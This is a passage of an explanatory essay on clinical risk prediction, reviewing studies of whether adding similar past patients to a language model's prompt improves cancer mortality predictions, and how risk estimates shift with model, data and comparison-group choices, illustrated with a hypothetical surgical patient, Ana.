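They used 14,164 records of patients with 11 types of cancer, all from one Boston hospital, and had the model predict from the discharge summary whether each patient would die within 90 days. About 16% did, ranging from 6.5% for breast cancer to 27.4% for pancreatic cancer. The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. It had to answer with one of two words, and the researchers used the probability it gave to the word for death as its risk score. They kept 5,666 records, with 912 deaths, for the final test and compared five prompts on them:

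| Prompt | AUROC | Accuracy | Share predicted to die |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note alone, Anil and colleagues' wording | 0.828 | 47% | 69% |
| Note alone, same wording as the prompts with examples | 0.858 | 75% | 36% |
| Note and five random patients | 0.809 | 83% | 18% |
| Note and five similar patients | 0.818 | 83% | 18% |
| Note and five similar patients, with their outcomes shuffled | 0.825 | 83% | 18% |

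The table shows plain averages over the 11 cancers. Zhan and colleagues gave more weight to the cancers with more precise results in their main comparisons, so the differences below don't match the table exactly.

The main comparison was between showing the model similar patients and showing it random ones. Before the test run, the researchers decided to treat the two as equivalent if the whole 95% interval for the difference in score lay within 0.03 of zero. The model's predictions scored 0.006 higher with similar patients, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.018, so by that standard choosing patients by similarity made little or no difference.

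Adding example patients to the note lowered the model's score, by 0.034 when the examples were similar patients and by 0.043 when they were random. The model ranked a patient who died above one who survived about 86 times in 100 with the note alone, and about 82 times with five similar patients added. Similar patients lowered the score in 10 of the 11 cancers and left it unchanged in the other.

Wording alone accounted for a difference of 0.025. A researcher who compared the prompt that included similar patients with the worse of the two prompts without examples would have seen a much smaller loss and might have attributed it to chance.

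The shuffled prompt attached the neighbours' outcomes to the wrong patients to test whether the model learns which kinds of patient tend to die. If it does, shuffling should make its predictions worse, but it didn't. The test is weaker than it looks, because in 48% of cases all five neighbours had the same outcome, nearly always survival, so shuffling changed nothing.

### Better searches, shorter notes and a bigger model

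The search may have found the wrong patients. Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with a newer embedding that carried more information about prognosis. This time, the model did better with similar patients than with random ones by 0.021 (interval 0.010 to 0.033), so the earlier equivalence holds only for the original embedding. Better matching recovered about half the loss from adding examples, but the model still did better by 0.019 with no examples.

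Replacing every note with a summary of up to 250 words narrowed the gap further, but adding similar patients still lowered the AUROC by 0.007. This was the closest the researchers came to Anil and colleagues' best method.

Zhan and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It scored 0.871 with the note alone, 0.855 with random patients and 0.848 with similar ones. This model did slightly worse with similar patients than with random ones, but the smaller model showed the opposite tendency, so the researchers don't conclude that similarity makes predictions worse.

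### Why accuracy went up

The model's accuracy rose from 75% to 83% when it was shown similar patients, but it rose just as much when it was shown random ones. The increase therefore isn't evidence that choosing similar patients helped.

Accuracy depends on the cutoff score for predicting death, which here was 0.5. With the note alone, the model predicted death for 36% of patients, more than twice as many as died. Adding examples lowered this to 18%, which removed many false alarms even though the model became worse at ranking patients by risk.

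A developer can get the same benefit without examples by changing the cut-off. Zhan and colleagues used other patients to find the most accurate cut-off for each cancer, then applied it to the scores from the note alone. Accuracy rose to 86.5% and was higher than with examples in all 11 cancers. But this is hardly a better way to find patients in danger, since the new cut-offs flagged only 9% of patients, and predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 83.6%. Similarly, an aid that predicted no complication for all 10,000 of Ana's predecessors would have been right for 95% of them.

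Ana needs a percentage, so the Brier score matters more to her. It improved a lot, from 0.227 with the note alone to 0.144 with similar patients and 0.145 with random ones. But ignoring the notes and giving every patient the death rate for their type of cancer would score about 0.132, better than the 8-billion-parameter model did with any of the five prompts. That method could not separate patients with the same cancer, though. The larger model reached 0.123 with similar patients. Zhan and colleagues warn against reading either model's raw outputs as risks. A hospital would first have to calibrate them on its own patients.

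### How the examples changed the answers

The search did find informative patients. Zhan and colleagues used the share of deaths among the five neighbours as a risk score, without a language model, and got an AUROC of 0.72. Five random patients gave 0.52, about the same as guessing. In Lee, Maslove and Dubin's intensive-care study, a similar count over ten neighbours reached 0.759. But the language model could already reach 0.86 from the patient's own note.

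To see how the model combined the two, the researchers fitted a formula to its answers:

$$\text{answer with examples}\approx 0.55\times\text{answer from the note alone}+0.43\times\text{deaths among the five}$$

The answers are log-odds, and every quantity is in standard deviations from its average for that cancer. If the examples had no influence, the weights would be 1 and 0.

These weights can reverse the risk ranking of two patients. Suppose the first patient's risk, judged from their note, is one standard deviation above average, but deaths among their neighbours are one standard deviation below average. The second patient's risk, judged from their note, is average, and deaths among their neighbours are one standard deviation above average. The formula gives the first patient a score of 0.55 − 0.43 = 0.12 and the second a score of 0.43. The second patient therefore ranks higher, although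 the first would rank higher based on the note alone, which is the better guide.

Random examples had a similar but smaller effect, with weights of 0.78 for the note and 0.17 for the number of deaths. The number of deaths among the random patients affected the answer even though it was due to chance and contained no information about the new patient.

Zhan and colleagues propose that examples partly replace a strong signal with a weaker one, or with noise if the examples are random. This can fully explain the observed AUROC of 0.82 only if the neighbours' outcomes add little to what is in the note. Two independent signals with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.72, mixed with the weights in the formula, would reach about 0.88 if both follow bell curves. If the neighbours' outcomes only repeat part of what is in the note, the same mixture would reach about 0.83. It is plausible that these outcomes add little,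 because the search picked the neighbours using the same note that the model read.

In a run on development patients, the researchers compared similar patients with randomly chosen ones, keeping the number of deaths the same in both groups. The random patients gave a higher AUROC in all 11 cancers, by 0.019 overall. So with the number of deaths matched, similarity didn't help and may have done some harm. The model might confuse details of similar patients with those of the patient in question, but the experiment didn't test this.

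The other complication is that adding five full notes lengthened the prompt from about 2,700 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 16,000, and language models tend to use information less reliably in long prompts. This could also explain why summaries harmed predictions less. The researchers didn't test a prompt padded with irrelevant text, which would have separated the effect of length from the effect of the examples.

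The model did not seem to lose the relevant information when similar patients were added to the prompt. Zhan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict deaths from the model's internal activity. With five similar patients in the prompt, the model's answers scored 0.795 on the development patients, while the classifier scored 0.845, almost exactly what the model's answers had scored without examples. Some of the classifier's score may come from the similar patients' outcomes, which the internal activity also reflects.

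Past cases can improve a language model's estimate, but putting five of them in a prompt was a poor way to use them. They were more useful when a program learned from many at once. A classifier trained on the language model's internal activity for 8,126 records reached 0.868 on the test patients, slightly better than the model's answers from the note alone. Combining the model's score with that of a simple classifier trained on the words in past patients' notes reached 0.866, and its Brier score of 0.093 was the best of any method in the study.

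### Where similar cases might still help

All of these results come from one hospital and one family of fairly small models. Zhan and colleagues also switched off the step in which Qwen3 reasons before it answers, which might have helped it identify and disregard irrelevant examples. Adding examples hurt the larger model's predictions less than the smaller one's, so a much stronger model might be unaffected or even benefit, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

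The researchers always used five examples, and they shortened about half of the notes. They set the 0.03 margin after seeing early results for three of the cancers, but before looking at any of the test patients. None of these choices seems likely to have produced the main result, which also held after they excluded patients discharged to hospice care, whose notes make the outcome almost obvious.

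The kind of note may matter more. A discharge summary covers the whole hospital stay and often shows how ill the patient is, so other patients' cases add little information. Zhan and colleagues suggest that similar cases may help more when the patient's own notes are less informative, when the examples are short and uniform, and when good and bad outcomes are about equally common. Anil and colleagues' glioma patients fit parts of this description, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

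Some of this applies to Ana too. Her record can't describe how the operation went, because she hasn't had it yet. But complications are uncommon, so five neighbours are a noisy guide. If 20% of people like her have a complication, there is a 33% chance that none of her five neighbours had one, a 41% chance that one did and a 26% chance that two or more did. If a model's answer follows the number of complications among the neighbours it is shown, as Qwen3's did, Ana's estimate will depend partly on chance.

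### Does it matter how the program searches?

Including similar patients helped in a study with a different design. *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jeon, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACER, a system that uses GPT-4o-mini to predict deaths and hospital readmissions. Its prompt contains the patient's likely course of disease, passages from their notes, and short histories of five similar patients. When the researchers left out the similar patients, the share of deaths that TRACER correctly predicted fell from 71% to 50%, and the share of readmissions fell from 78% to 70%.

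TRACER shows short histories instead of full notes, which may help for the same reason that summaries did in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. The results also count yes-or-no predictions, so a model that predicts death more readily will catch more deaths even if it is no better at ranking patients by risk. The researchers' other main measure, macro F1, accounts for false alarms and also fell, from 0.82 to 0.75 for deaths, but it too depends on the cut-off for predicting death. The main experiments don't use randomly chosen patients as examples, so they can't show whether the benefit came from similarity or from having examples at all.

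TRACER measures similarity by how much two patients' recent diagnoses, procedures and medications overlap:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The similarity score is the number of items found in both patients' records, divided by the number found in at least one of them. If Ana's recent records show diabetes, kidney disease, high blood pressure and metformin, and Ben's show diabetes, kidney disease and insulin, they share two items out of five, for a score of 0.4.

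Jeon and colleagues compared this rule with two others, one that uses only the last visit instead of the last two and one that compares embeddings of patients' whole histories.

| Search rule | Macro F1, deaths | Macro F1, readmissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap over the last two visits | 0.8830 | 0.7942 |
| Overlap at the last visit | 0.8787 | 0.7904 |
| Embedding of the whole history | 0.8798 | 0.7907 |

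One argument that exact overlap works better is that an embedding can place two conditions close together even if their risks are very different. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and septic shock, its most dangerous form, are close in meaning, but septic shock is far more often fatal. The argument is sound, but exact overlap has the opposite weakness, since it counts sepsis as no more similar to septic shock than to a broken wrist.

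The table only weakly supports either side. The winning rule leads the embedding by less than 0.004, and the researchers report only that the standard deviation between runs was below 0.06. Overlap at the last visit did slightly worse than the embedding. Zhan and colleagues' comparison of two embeddings is better evidence that the search matters, since the newer one gained 0.017 with an interval that excluded zero. Neither study tried a similarity measure learned from outcomes, which should in principle find the most informative neighbours.

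### What doctors mean by similar

Another way to judge a search is to ask whether doctors agree with it. Zelina, Řeháček and colleagues (2026), in *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes*, used the notes of 4,267 Czech breast cancer patients. They chose ten typical patients and five others to compare with each. Three clinicians rated every pair from 0 to 10 on ten aspects of similarity, and the researchers checked whether their program ranked each group of five in the same order as the clinicians' ratings.

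They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation. Five patients make ten pairs. The correlation is the number of pairs that the program and the clinicians put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by ten. Chance would give a correlation of zero. The last column converts the results for one of the best versions of the program, ignoring ties.

| Aspect | Correlation | Pairs in the same order, out of ten |
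| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of treatment, such as surgery or chemotherapy | 0.62 | 8.1 |
| Family history | 0.62 | 8.1 |
| Treatment strategy | 0.47 | 7.4 |
| Type of tumour | 0.37 | 6.9 |
| Allergies | 0.34 | 6.7 |
| Side effects | 0.23 | 6.2 |
| Medical history | 0.16 | 5.8 |
| Age | 0.15 | 5.8 |
| Medication | 0.15 | 5.8 |
| Social history | 0.05 | 5.3 |

Zelina and colleagues regard the program's rankings as mostly random for six of the ten aspects: age, medical history, social history, medication, allergies and side effects. The rankings for age were poor because the text of the notes didn't include it. For social history, allergies and side effects, the clinicians often disagreed, so there was no clear standard for the program to meet.

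A program like this might find Ana plenty of people who had the same operation, but it was close to guessing on age and medical history, which raise her risk most. The study had only 50 pairs of patients, and newer embeddings may do better. Even so, Zhan and colleagues saw something similar. Their original embedding found neighbours who shared the patient's type of admission 43% of the time, compared with 24% for random patients. But the neighbours differed from the patient in age by 12.6 years on average, hardly less than the 14.6 years for random patients.

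Agreement with doctors is also a different goal from prediction. Zelina and colleagues didn't test whether the neighbours' outcomes predicted anything, so a random control isn't relevant. Doctors might learn little about the risk of a complication from patients they recognise as similar, or learn a lot from patients who look nothing alike.

### Similar cases for other tasks

Similar cases may help language models on tasks other than predicting outcomes. Chen and colleagues tested MED-COPILOT, with GPT-4.1-mini as the model, on two kinds of task. In one, the model read most of an intensive-care note and wrote the treatment plan. In the other, it answered medical exam questions. They gave the model similar cases alone, medical guidelines alone, and then both together.

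| Added to the prompt | Correct on MedQA | Correct on clinical questions from MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| Similar cases | 85.1% | 91.4% |
| Guidelines | 87.0% | 95.2% |
| Both | 91.2% | 97.1% |

Similar cases helped on both exams, though guidelines helped more. The treatment plans also came closer to what doctors had written. But half of MED-COPILOT's cases come from the same hospital database as the test notes, so they may have helped by showing the model how that hospital's doctors write. Random notes from the database could have done the same, but Chen and colleagues didn't test them.

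HemaGuide is an AI agent that recommends treatments for blood cancers. Zoller, Kalz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, gave it a library of more than 2,000 cases that specialists had discussed at tumour boards, the meetings where they agree on a patient's treatment. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026), the agent sorts each new case into one of three modes: following guideline flowcharts, interpreting genetic variants, or retrieving similar past cases along with relevant research.

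HemaGuide's recommendations matched the tumour board's decisions in 81.8% of 555 cases from a second hospital, and in 82.8% of 64 cases during a one-month trial in which it ran in the background without affecting care. Zoller and colleagues also tested 11 configurations, from a plain language model to the full agent, and found that no single component was enough for every type of case. The abstract doesn't mention a configuration that used random cases instead of similar ones. Because only one of HemaGuide's modes retrieves similar patients, the overall figures are weak evidence of how much those patients contribute.

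Past decisions are an obvious guide to what a board will decide next, but a less certain guide to what will help the patient, because an agent that copies a board will also copy its mistakes. The German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) press release *New AI system provides treatment recommendations for complex blood cancers* (2026) says the team is preparing a clinical trial to test whether HemaGuide improves care and long-term outcomes.

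### An experiment that could settle the question

Zhan and colleagues' study is the only one of these known to have compared similar cases with random ones. A convincing test would keep that comparison and add what their experiment lacked. For a patient like Ana, it could use six prompts with identical instructions:

| Added to the patient's record | What it would reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | How well the model does by itself |
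| Irrelevant text as long as five cases | Whether a long prompt does harm |
| Random patients | Whether any examples help |
| Random patients, with as many complications as the similar ones | Whether the model only follows the number of complications |
| Similar patients | Whether likeness helps beyond that number |
| Only the complication rate among similar patients | Whether the model needs to see the cases at all |

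If the model predicted better when shown similar patients than when shown a random set with the same number of complications, it would be learning something from the cases beyond the complication rate. If it predicted just as well from the rate alone, a developer could leave the cases out of the prompt and calculate the rate from hundreds of patients instead of five.

The researchers should test a frontier model that reasons before answering, using patients from several hospitals and both rare and common outcomes. They should also compare several ways of searching for similar cases, including one learned from outcomes, and score the results by AUROC, calibration, and how often a prediction falls on the wrong side of the patient's own threshold.

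Such a test would have to be large. Zhan and colleagues' data included 912 deaths, which let them measure the difference between similar and random patients to within about 0.012. Halving that uncertainty would take about four times as many events. For a complication that affects 5% of patients, that would require records of roughly 73,000 operations.

A smaller experiment could test Zhan and colleagues' explanation directly. Researchers could remove information from each patient's note in stages, such as the laboratory results and then the account of the hospital stay, while keeping the same neighbours as examples. If the examples worsen predictions because they displace more useful information in the note, they should start to help once the note is no more informative than they are. The easiest step would be to add random examples to Anil and colleagues' original test, but the patients'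 records aren't public, so someone with access to them would have to run it.

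## How far one person's estimate moves when the choice changes

Ana's five rates run from 2% to 20%, so if an aid advises against surgery at a risk of 10% or more, its advice to her depends on the group it used. But Ana is invented, and the choice might matter less for real patients. Two developers could pick different features or databases and still get similar estimates for nearly everyone. Several research teams have checked this by building many versions of a model and comparing their predictions for the same people.

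Part of the movement is due to chance, because another 25 people like Ana would probably have had more or fewer complications than five. To estimate the effect of chance, a program can draw 25 patients at random from her 25 matches, allowing repeats, and recalculate the rate. The last column shows how often such a draw would reverse the advice.

| Past patients | Rate | Advice | Draws that reverse it |
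| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone who had the operation | 5% | Operate | Under 1% |
| Aged 70 or over | 8% | Operate | Under 1% |
| Reduced kidney function | 12% | Don't operate | 3% |
| Operated on by Ana's surgeon | 2% | Operate | Under 1% |
| Ana's age band and both her conditions | 20% | Don't operate | 10% |

The advice based on each group is fairly stable, so a doctor who saw only one of these rates would have little reason to suspect that another group would lead to the opposite advice. More patients would make each rate more reliable, but the rates could still lead to conflicting advice.

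### Six models of heart disease risk

The best-known study of this problem is *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (Pate, Emsley and colleagues, 2019). At the time, English guidelines told doctors to consider a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for anyone with at least a 10% risk of heart disease or stroke within ten years. Doctors estimated this risk with a model called QRISK2. Pate and colleagues built a similar model from the records of 3.86 million patients, added information in steps, and compared the resulting predictions for 200,000 women and 200,000 men. The table shows how the predictions changed for the women whose risk was 9% to 10% according to the first model.

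| Model | What the researchers added | Range covering 95% of these women's risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Nothing (QRISK2's predictors) | 9–10%, by selection |
| B | Predictors from the newer QRISK3, such as migraine and severe mental illness | 8.0–13.5% |
| C | Alcohol abuse, anxiety, thickened heart muscle and frequent use of health care | 7.7–16.1% |
| D | The date the patient entered the study | 4.9–15.0% |
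| E | Region of England | 4.6–15.5% |
| F | More realistic values for missing measurements | 4.4–16.3% |

The standard 95% confidence interval for these women under model A ran from 9.1% to 9.9% on average. A doctor who relied on it would have thought the estimate was accurate to within half a percentage point.

Measures of overall performance did not reveal the problem either. Harrell's C, a version of the AUROC for events that happen over time, was 0.86 for women under model A and 0.87 under all the others. The patients were aged 25 to 84, so many of the pairs that this measure compares consist of a younger person and a much older one, whom any reasonable model will rank correctly.

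Only 3% of the women and 4% of the men crossed the 10% risk threshold for statins when model F replaced model A. But the choice of model mattered a lot for people near the threshold. Of the women with an estimated risk of 9% to 10% under model A, 29% had an estimate of 10% or more under model F. Of those with an estimate of 10% to 11% under model A, 57% fell below 10%.

Pate and colleagues then applied the models to England's population in 2016. Under model A, 6.7 million people were at or above the threshold, and 3.8 million of them fell below it under model F. Most of this change came from accounting for the entry date. Heart disease and stroke had become about 4% less common each year, which halves the rate in 17 years. A model that ignores the date uses patients from 1998 to estimate risk in 2016 as if the rate had not changed, so the two models differ mainly in which years' patients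 they count as similar.

A follow-up, *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions* (Pate, van Staa and Emsley, 2020), checked this choice against later outcomes. The researchers trained a model on patients who entered before 2010 and tested it on those who entered afterwards. Without the entry date, the model substantially overestimated the later patients' risk. Adding the date removed most of the error and lowered the average predicted risk by about a third. Growing use of statins explained little of the decline. The researchers wanted others to repeat the result in a different database before anyone changed medical practice.

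Much of the 3.8 million therefore probably reflects an error that a developer could find and correct, rather than a disagreement that data cannot settle. But the date does not explain all the variation. Models B and C left it out, and their estimates of the women's risks still ranged from about 8% to 16%. Data on diet and exercise, which the database lacked, could have moved the estimates further.

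### Building the same model again

Even if a developer never changes the predictors, a different sample of patients would produce a different model. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, call the collection of models that could have resulted a "multiverse". They explore it with the bootstrap, the same kind of resampling as in Ana's table:

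1. Build the model on n patients and record its prediction for each of them.
2. Draw n patients at random from the same data, allowing repeats.
3. Build a new model on this sample, repeating every step of the original method, including any selection of predictors.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of each original patient.
5. Repeat the last three steps at least 200 times and compare the predictions for each person.

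The *classification instability index* is the share of these new models that put a person on the opposite side of the decision threshold from the original model. The last column of Ana's table is this index, calculated with a simple rate instead of a model.

Riley and colleagues tried the method on data from heart attack patients, using eight predictors to estimate the risk of death within 30 days. They built one model on all 40,830 patients and another on a random 500.

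| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 2,851 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Average change in a person's estimate | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Range for someone with an original estimate of 20% | 15–25% | About 0–80% |

The smaller model had the higher AUROC, so a developer who looked only at that score might have preferred it. With a 10% threshold, some people whose risk it estimated at 20% had an instability index of 15% to 20%. With the full data, the index was small except for people whose estimates were very close to 10%.

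Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, used simulated patients whose true risks they knew. For one person with a true risk of about 50%, 1,000 models built on 100 patients each gave estimates from 14% to 85%. With 5,000 patients per model, the estimates for a person with that risk stayed within about ten percentage points of the true risk.

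### How many patients stand behind one estimate

Another measure expresses this uncertainty as a number of patients. *Effective sample size*, which *Effective sample size* (2023) proposed for regression models, is the number of people with the same predictor values whose outcome rate would be as uncertain as the model's prediction. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, extended it to machine learning. For a predicted risk p, it is

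$$N^*=\frac{p(1-p)}{\text{variance of the prediction}}$$

If the prediction is the rate among Ana's 25 matches, the formula gives an effective sample size of 25. Suppose a regression puts her risk at 12%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points across bootstrap versions. Her effective sample size is then 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.03², or about 117. The database has only 25 people who match her exactly, but the regression also uses data from patients less like her, which makes its estimate as stable as a rate from 117 exact matches.

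Thomassen and colleagues trained five kinds of model on data from 23,034 American heart attack patients, using the same candidate predictors for each model. All five had an AUROC of 0.82 or 0.83 on patients from other countries. The last column converts each median into the typical error due to chance for a patient with the average risk in these data, 7%.

| Model | Median effective sample size | Range | Typical chance error |
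| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12–63,125 | 0.5 points |
| Elastic net (a penalised regression) | 1,930 | 59–6,299 | 0.6 points |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 353 | 3–2,595 | 1.4 points |
| Neural network | 193 | 2–942 | 1.8 points |
| Random forest | 4 | 1–1,643 | 13 points |

The random forest's estimate for a typical patient was about as unreliable as a death rate calculated from four people. The researchers used the program's default settings for the forest, so forests with other settings may do much better. The regression's maximum is larger than the whole dataset. This can happen for patients with very low predicted risks, because the number measures the estimate's stability and doesn't count real people.

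A large effective sample size also doesn't show that a prediction is right. The definition of effective sample size assumes that the model is correct, and the model determines who counts as similar. A regression that left out Ana's surgeon could count thousands of patients as similar to her even if hardly any of them had that surgeon. Thomassen and colleagues imagine a patient who hears that a figure reflects many people of similar age and health, and asks whether any of them were women.

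### Three sources of movement

An estimate can move because of sampling noise, the type of model, or the population and features. Barreñada and colleagues compared these sources using their 594 versions of an ovarian cancer model. They trained each version 100 times, each time on a new random sample, and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 patients from Leuven. They repeated this with larger samples of artificial patients generated to resemble the real ones. In the table below, spread is the width of the range that covers 95% of a patient's estimates, averaged over the 100 patients. The last column is the average share of models that disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's risk was above 10%, a common threshold for surgery.

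| What varied | Spread with 400 training patients | Spread with 10,000 | Models in the minority, with 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample only | 22 points | 4 points | 1% |
| Type and settings of model (33 options) | 22 points | 18 points | 5% |
| Definitions and missing data (6 options) | 11 points | 9 points | 4% |
| Hospital that supplied the training data (3 options) | 15 points | 11 points | 8% |
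| Everything together | 46 points | 39 points | 11% |

More data removed most of the sampling noise but little of the other variation. The average AUROC stayed between 0.92 and 0.93, whether only the sample varied or everything did. The rows are only roughly comparable, because three estimates have less room to spread out than 100. But with three hospitals, a minority share of 8% means that for about one patient in four, one hospital's model gave different advice from the other two.

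Statisticians discourage some of the 33 modelling options, such as splitting patients into two groups at the median age, so a careful team might find that the estimate moves less. But every version used the same six predictors, and changing those would probably have added more movement. The hospital row shows what can happen when one hospital uses a model trained at another. About 37% of the tumours in the Leuven training data were malignant, compared with 23% in Malmö and 50% in Rome.

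Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, compared five types of model, each using the same six predictors to estimate the chance of a deep vein clot in 6,087 patients with leg symptoms. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84. One patient's estimates were 0% from a random forest, 1.1% from logistic regression, 1.2% from a neural network, 2.8% from a penalised regression and 10% from a support vector machine. The threshold was 2%, so the patient's diagnosis could depend on the model used.

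The random forest and the support vector machine were poorly calibrated, which a developer could have noticed. But logistic regression and the neural network led to different decisions even though both were well calibrated and had the same AUROC. At the 2% threshold, the regression flagged 98% of the patients with clots, while the neural network flagged 82% but raised far fewer false alarms. The researchers tested all five models on the same patients they had used for training, so the results may differ for new patients.

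Sometimes estimates differ because one model is wrong. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020) compared models' predictions of heart disease risk for 3.6 million English patients. According to Health Exec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction*, patients with a risk of about 10% on a conventional calculator got 2.9% to 9.2% from a random forest and 2.4% to 7.2% from a neural network. University of Manchester's *revolutionary algorithms underestimate risk to patients* explains that many machine learning methods don't account for patients who move away. Suppose 1,000 people have a 10% risk over ten years and half leave after five. The records will show about 75 events instead of 100, and a program that counts everyone who left as healthy will report a risk of 7.5%.

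Disagreement between models is therefore partly a sign of mistakes, which calibration checks or the Reconcile procedure can detect if they affect enough patients. The choice of population and features is harder to settle, because more records of the same kind don't show which choice is right. New outcomes can help, as they did with the entry date in the English data.

### Should an aid report the uncertainty?

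Most models give only a single percentage. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue that developers should also report how uncertain it is. From a wide interval, regulators can see that a model may have had too little data. Wide intervals can also show which groups the model serves badly and give a doctor reason to order another test. One member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable that figure could have been. This person thought an interval might have led to different treatment.

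Accounting for uncertainty can change the estimate itself. In one of the paper's examples, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's formula gives 5.1%, but the average over bootstrap versions of the model is 4.7%. Riley and colleagues consider the average the better estimate, and based on it he would not choose a biopsy.

The paper also gives reasons against showing uncertainty to patients. A 30% risk already means nobody knows what will happen to this person, and a range around the 30% adds a second kind of uncertainty that is hard to explain. Seeing the range could make patients anxious or reduce their trust in doctors, and the international body that sets standards for patient decision aids advises caution. Some patients don't want the information, and it may help little if there is only one treatment.

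According to decision theory, if Ana has to choose now, her choice should depend on her average risk over all the plausible values. With an average of 20%, she should decline the operation whether the range is 19% to 21% or 9% to 39%. The width matters mainly if she could wait for more evidence. Riley and colleagues conclude that developers should always quantify uncertainty, but that doctors should not show it to every patient by default. Whether to show it depends partly on how people react, which the next section covers.

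A more basic weakness of the usual interval is that it covers only sampling noise. The kidney group's interval of 10% to 14% is correct for kidney patients, but it excludes the 8% rate for Ana's age group. She might conclude from the narrow range that her risk is well known. An aid could give her a better idea of the uncertainty by showing her estimates from several reasonable groups.

### What this means for the five views

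The bootstrap results support Reichenbach's demand for enough data, and they show that a good AUROC is no evidence that a model has enough. The English heart study mostly supports Salmon. People's estimates changed when the researchers added features that earlier work had linked to heart disease, and the entry date then proved relevant in later patients.

The same study supports multicalibration, because the model without the date was wrong about patients who entered after 2010, a large group that anyone could have identified. But the clot study's estimates of 1.2% and 2.8% lead to opposite decisions, even though they would count as agreeing under most tolerances.

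These studies all measured risk, not benefit, so none of them tested whether patients would respond alike to treatment. The movement in the estimates also doesn't show that the choice must rest on values, because people can disagree about a fact for lack of evidence. The choice of hospital gives the fifth view some support, since a model meant for patients in Leuven should presumably be trained on data from patients there. The clot study supports it more strongly, because the choice between two well-calibrated models depended on how one weighs missed clots against false alarms.

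Whether the choice matters also depends on who is asking. Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model can be worth using if it improves outcomes across a population, even if an equally useful model would treat some of those people differently. That argument may satisfy a health service, but it doesn't help Ana decide which model to follow.

### A study that could decide between them

Researchers could collect records of one operation from several hospitals and have a supporter of each view write down a rule in advance. Each rule would estimate the risk of every patient in the following years. They would repeat this on bootstrap samples to see how much of the disagreement was noise, then look at the patients whom the rules put on opposite sides of the threshold. If one rule gave these patients a risk of 8% and another gave them 12%, about 400 of them would be enough for an 80% chance of telling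 which rule was right. If one patient in 20 belonged to this group, finding 400 would take records of about 8,000 operations.

This design could compare the rules of Reichenbach, Salmon and the multicalibration researchers. Including the view based on treatment response would require a randomised trial, which could check whether patients did better when their assigned treatment matched a rule's advice. To test the fifth view, the study could ask patients before the operation how much risk they would accept, and use their answers as the thresholds for calculating each rule's net benefit. If one rule did best at every threshold, purposes and values would matter less than the fifth view holds. If the best rule changed with the threshold, as it did for the two simple rules based on age and kidney function, developers would have to know how much risk patients would accept before choosing a rule.

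## Whether users can see and contest the choice

Ana and her doctor can question the choice of group only if the aid shows it to them. In Charles Shonubi's case, the trial court named its comparison group, the 117 other couriers, so the appeal judges were able to reject it.

### Exposing the choice and justifying it

An aid *exposes* its choice by stating what it matched on, how many cases it found and where they came from. It *justifies* the choice by explaining why it used these features for this decision rather than others. The description "25 patients aged 70 or over with diabetes and reduced kidney function" exposes the choice behind Ana's 20%. The aid would begin to justify that choice by adding that these features all raise the complication rate, and that too few of these patients had Ana's surgeon for it to count them separately.

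An aid can expose its choice of similar cases without justifying it, or the reverse. The full text of a database query shows how the cases were selected but not why. A fluent paragraph about why age matters can sound convincing even if the program never matched on age. Ana needs to see what the aid matched on to notice that it used an old kidney result. To argue that it should have counted her surgeon, she also needs to know why it didn't.

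Doctors have a particular reason to want to see and contest which cases an AI system treats as similar. Health Education England's *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)* points out that an AI prediction relies on the patient being similar enough to the cases used to train the system. A laboratory test's error rate stays fairly constant across broad categories of patients, so doctors learn to allow for it. An AI model's errors can depend on the patient in complicated and often unknown ways, which makes it harder to know when to doubt a prediction.

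### What deployed tools show

*Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Gray, Page and colleagues, reviewed 130 tools described in journal articles published before April 2024. The tools were in clinical use, had been tested in practice or were open to the public. Ninety expressed some uncertainty in their output, but 68 of those gave only a probability, such as "risk = 70%". A few added an interval. Fifty-one tools sorted patients into levels such as low and high risk, often with arbitrary cut-offs.

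Some tools don't make clear what their probabilities refer to. Gray and colleagues entered the details of a 54-year-old woman into a public tool for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep, and it returned "30.9% - low risk". This could mean that 31% of similar patients have the disorder, that she has it on 31% of nights, or that she has it for 31% of the time she is asleep. Gray and colleagues suggest wording the result as a number out of 100 similar patients. That would make clear what the 31% refers to, but users still wouldn't know which patients count as similar.

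The reviewers also found that almost none of the tools accounted for the other models their developers could have built from the same data. They did not count how many tools specify a comparison group.

### A disclosure for Ana

An aid could expose the main choices behind Ana's estimate in eight lines:

| Line | What Ana sees |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome | A serious complication within 30 days of the operation |
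| Compared with | Patients aged 70 or over with diabetes and reduced kidney function |
| Cases | 25, from the records of 10,000 people who had this operation |
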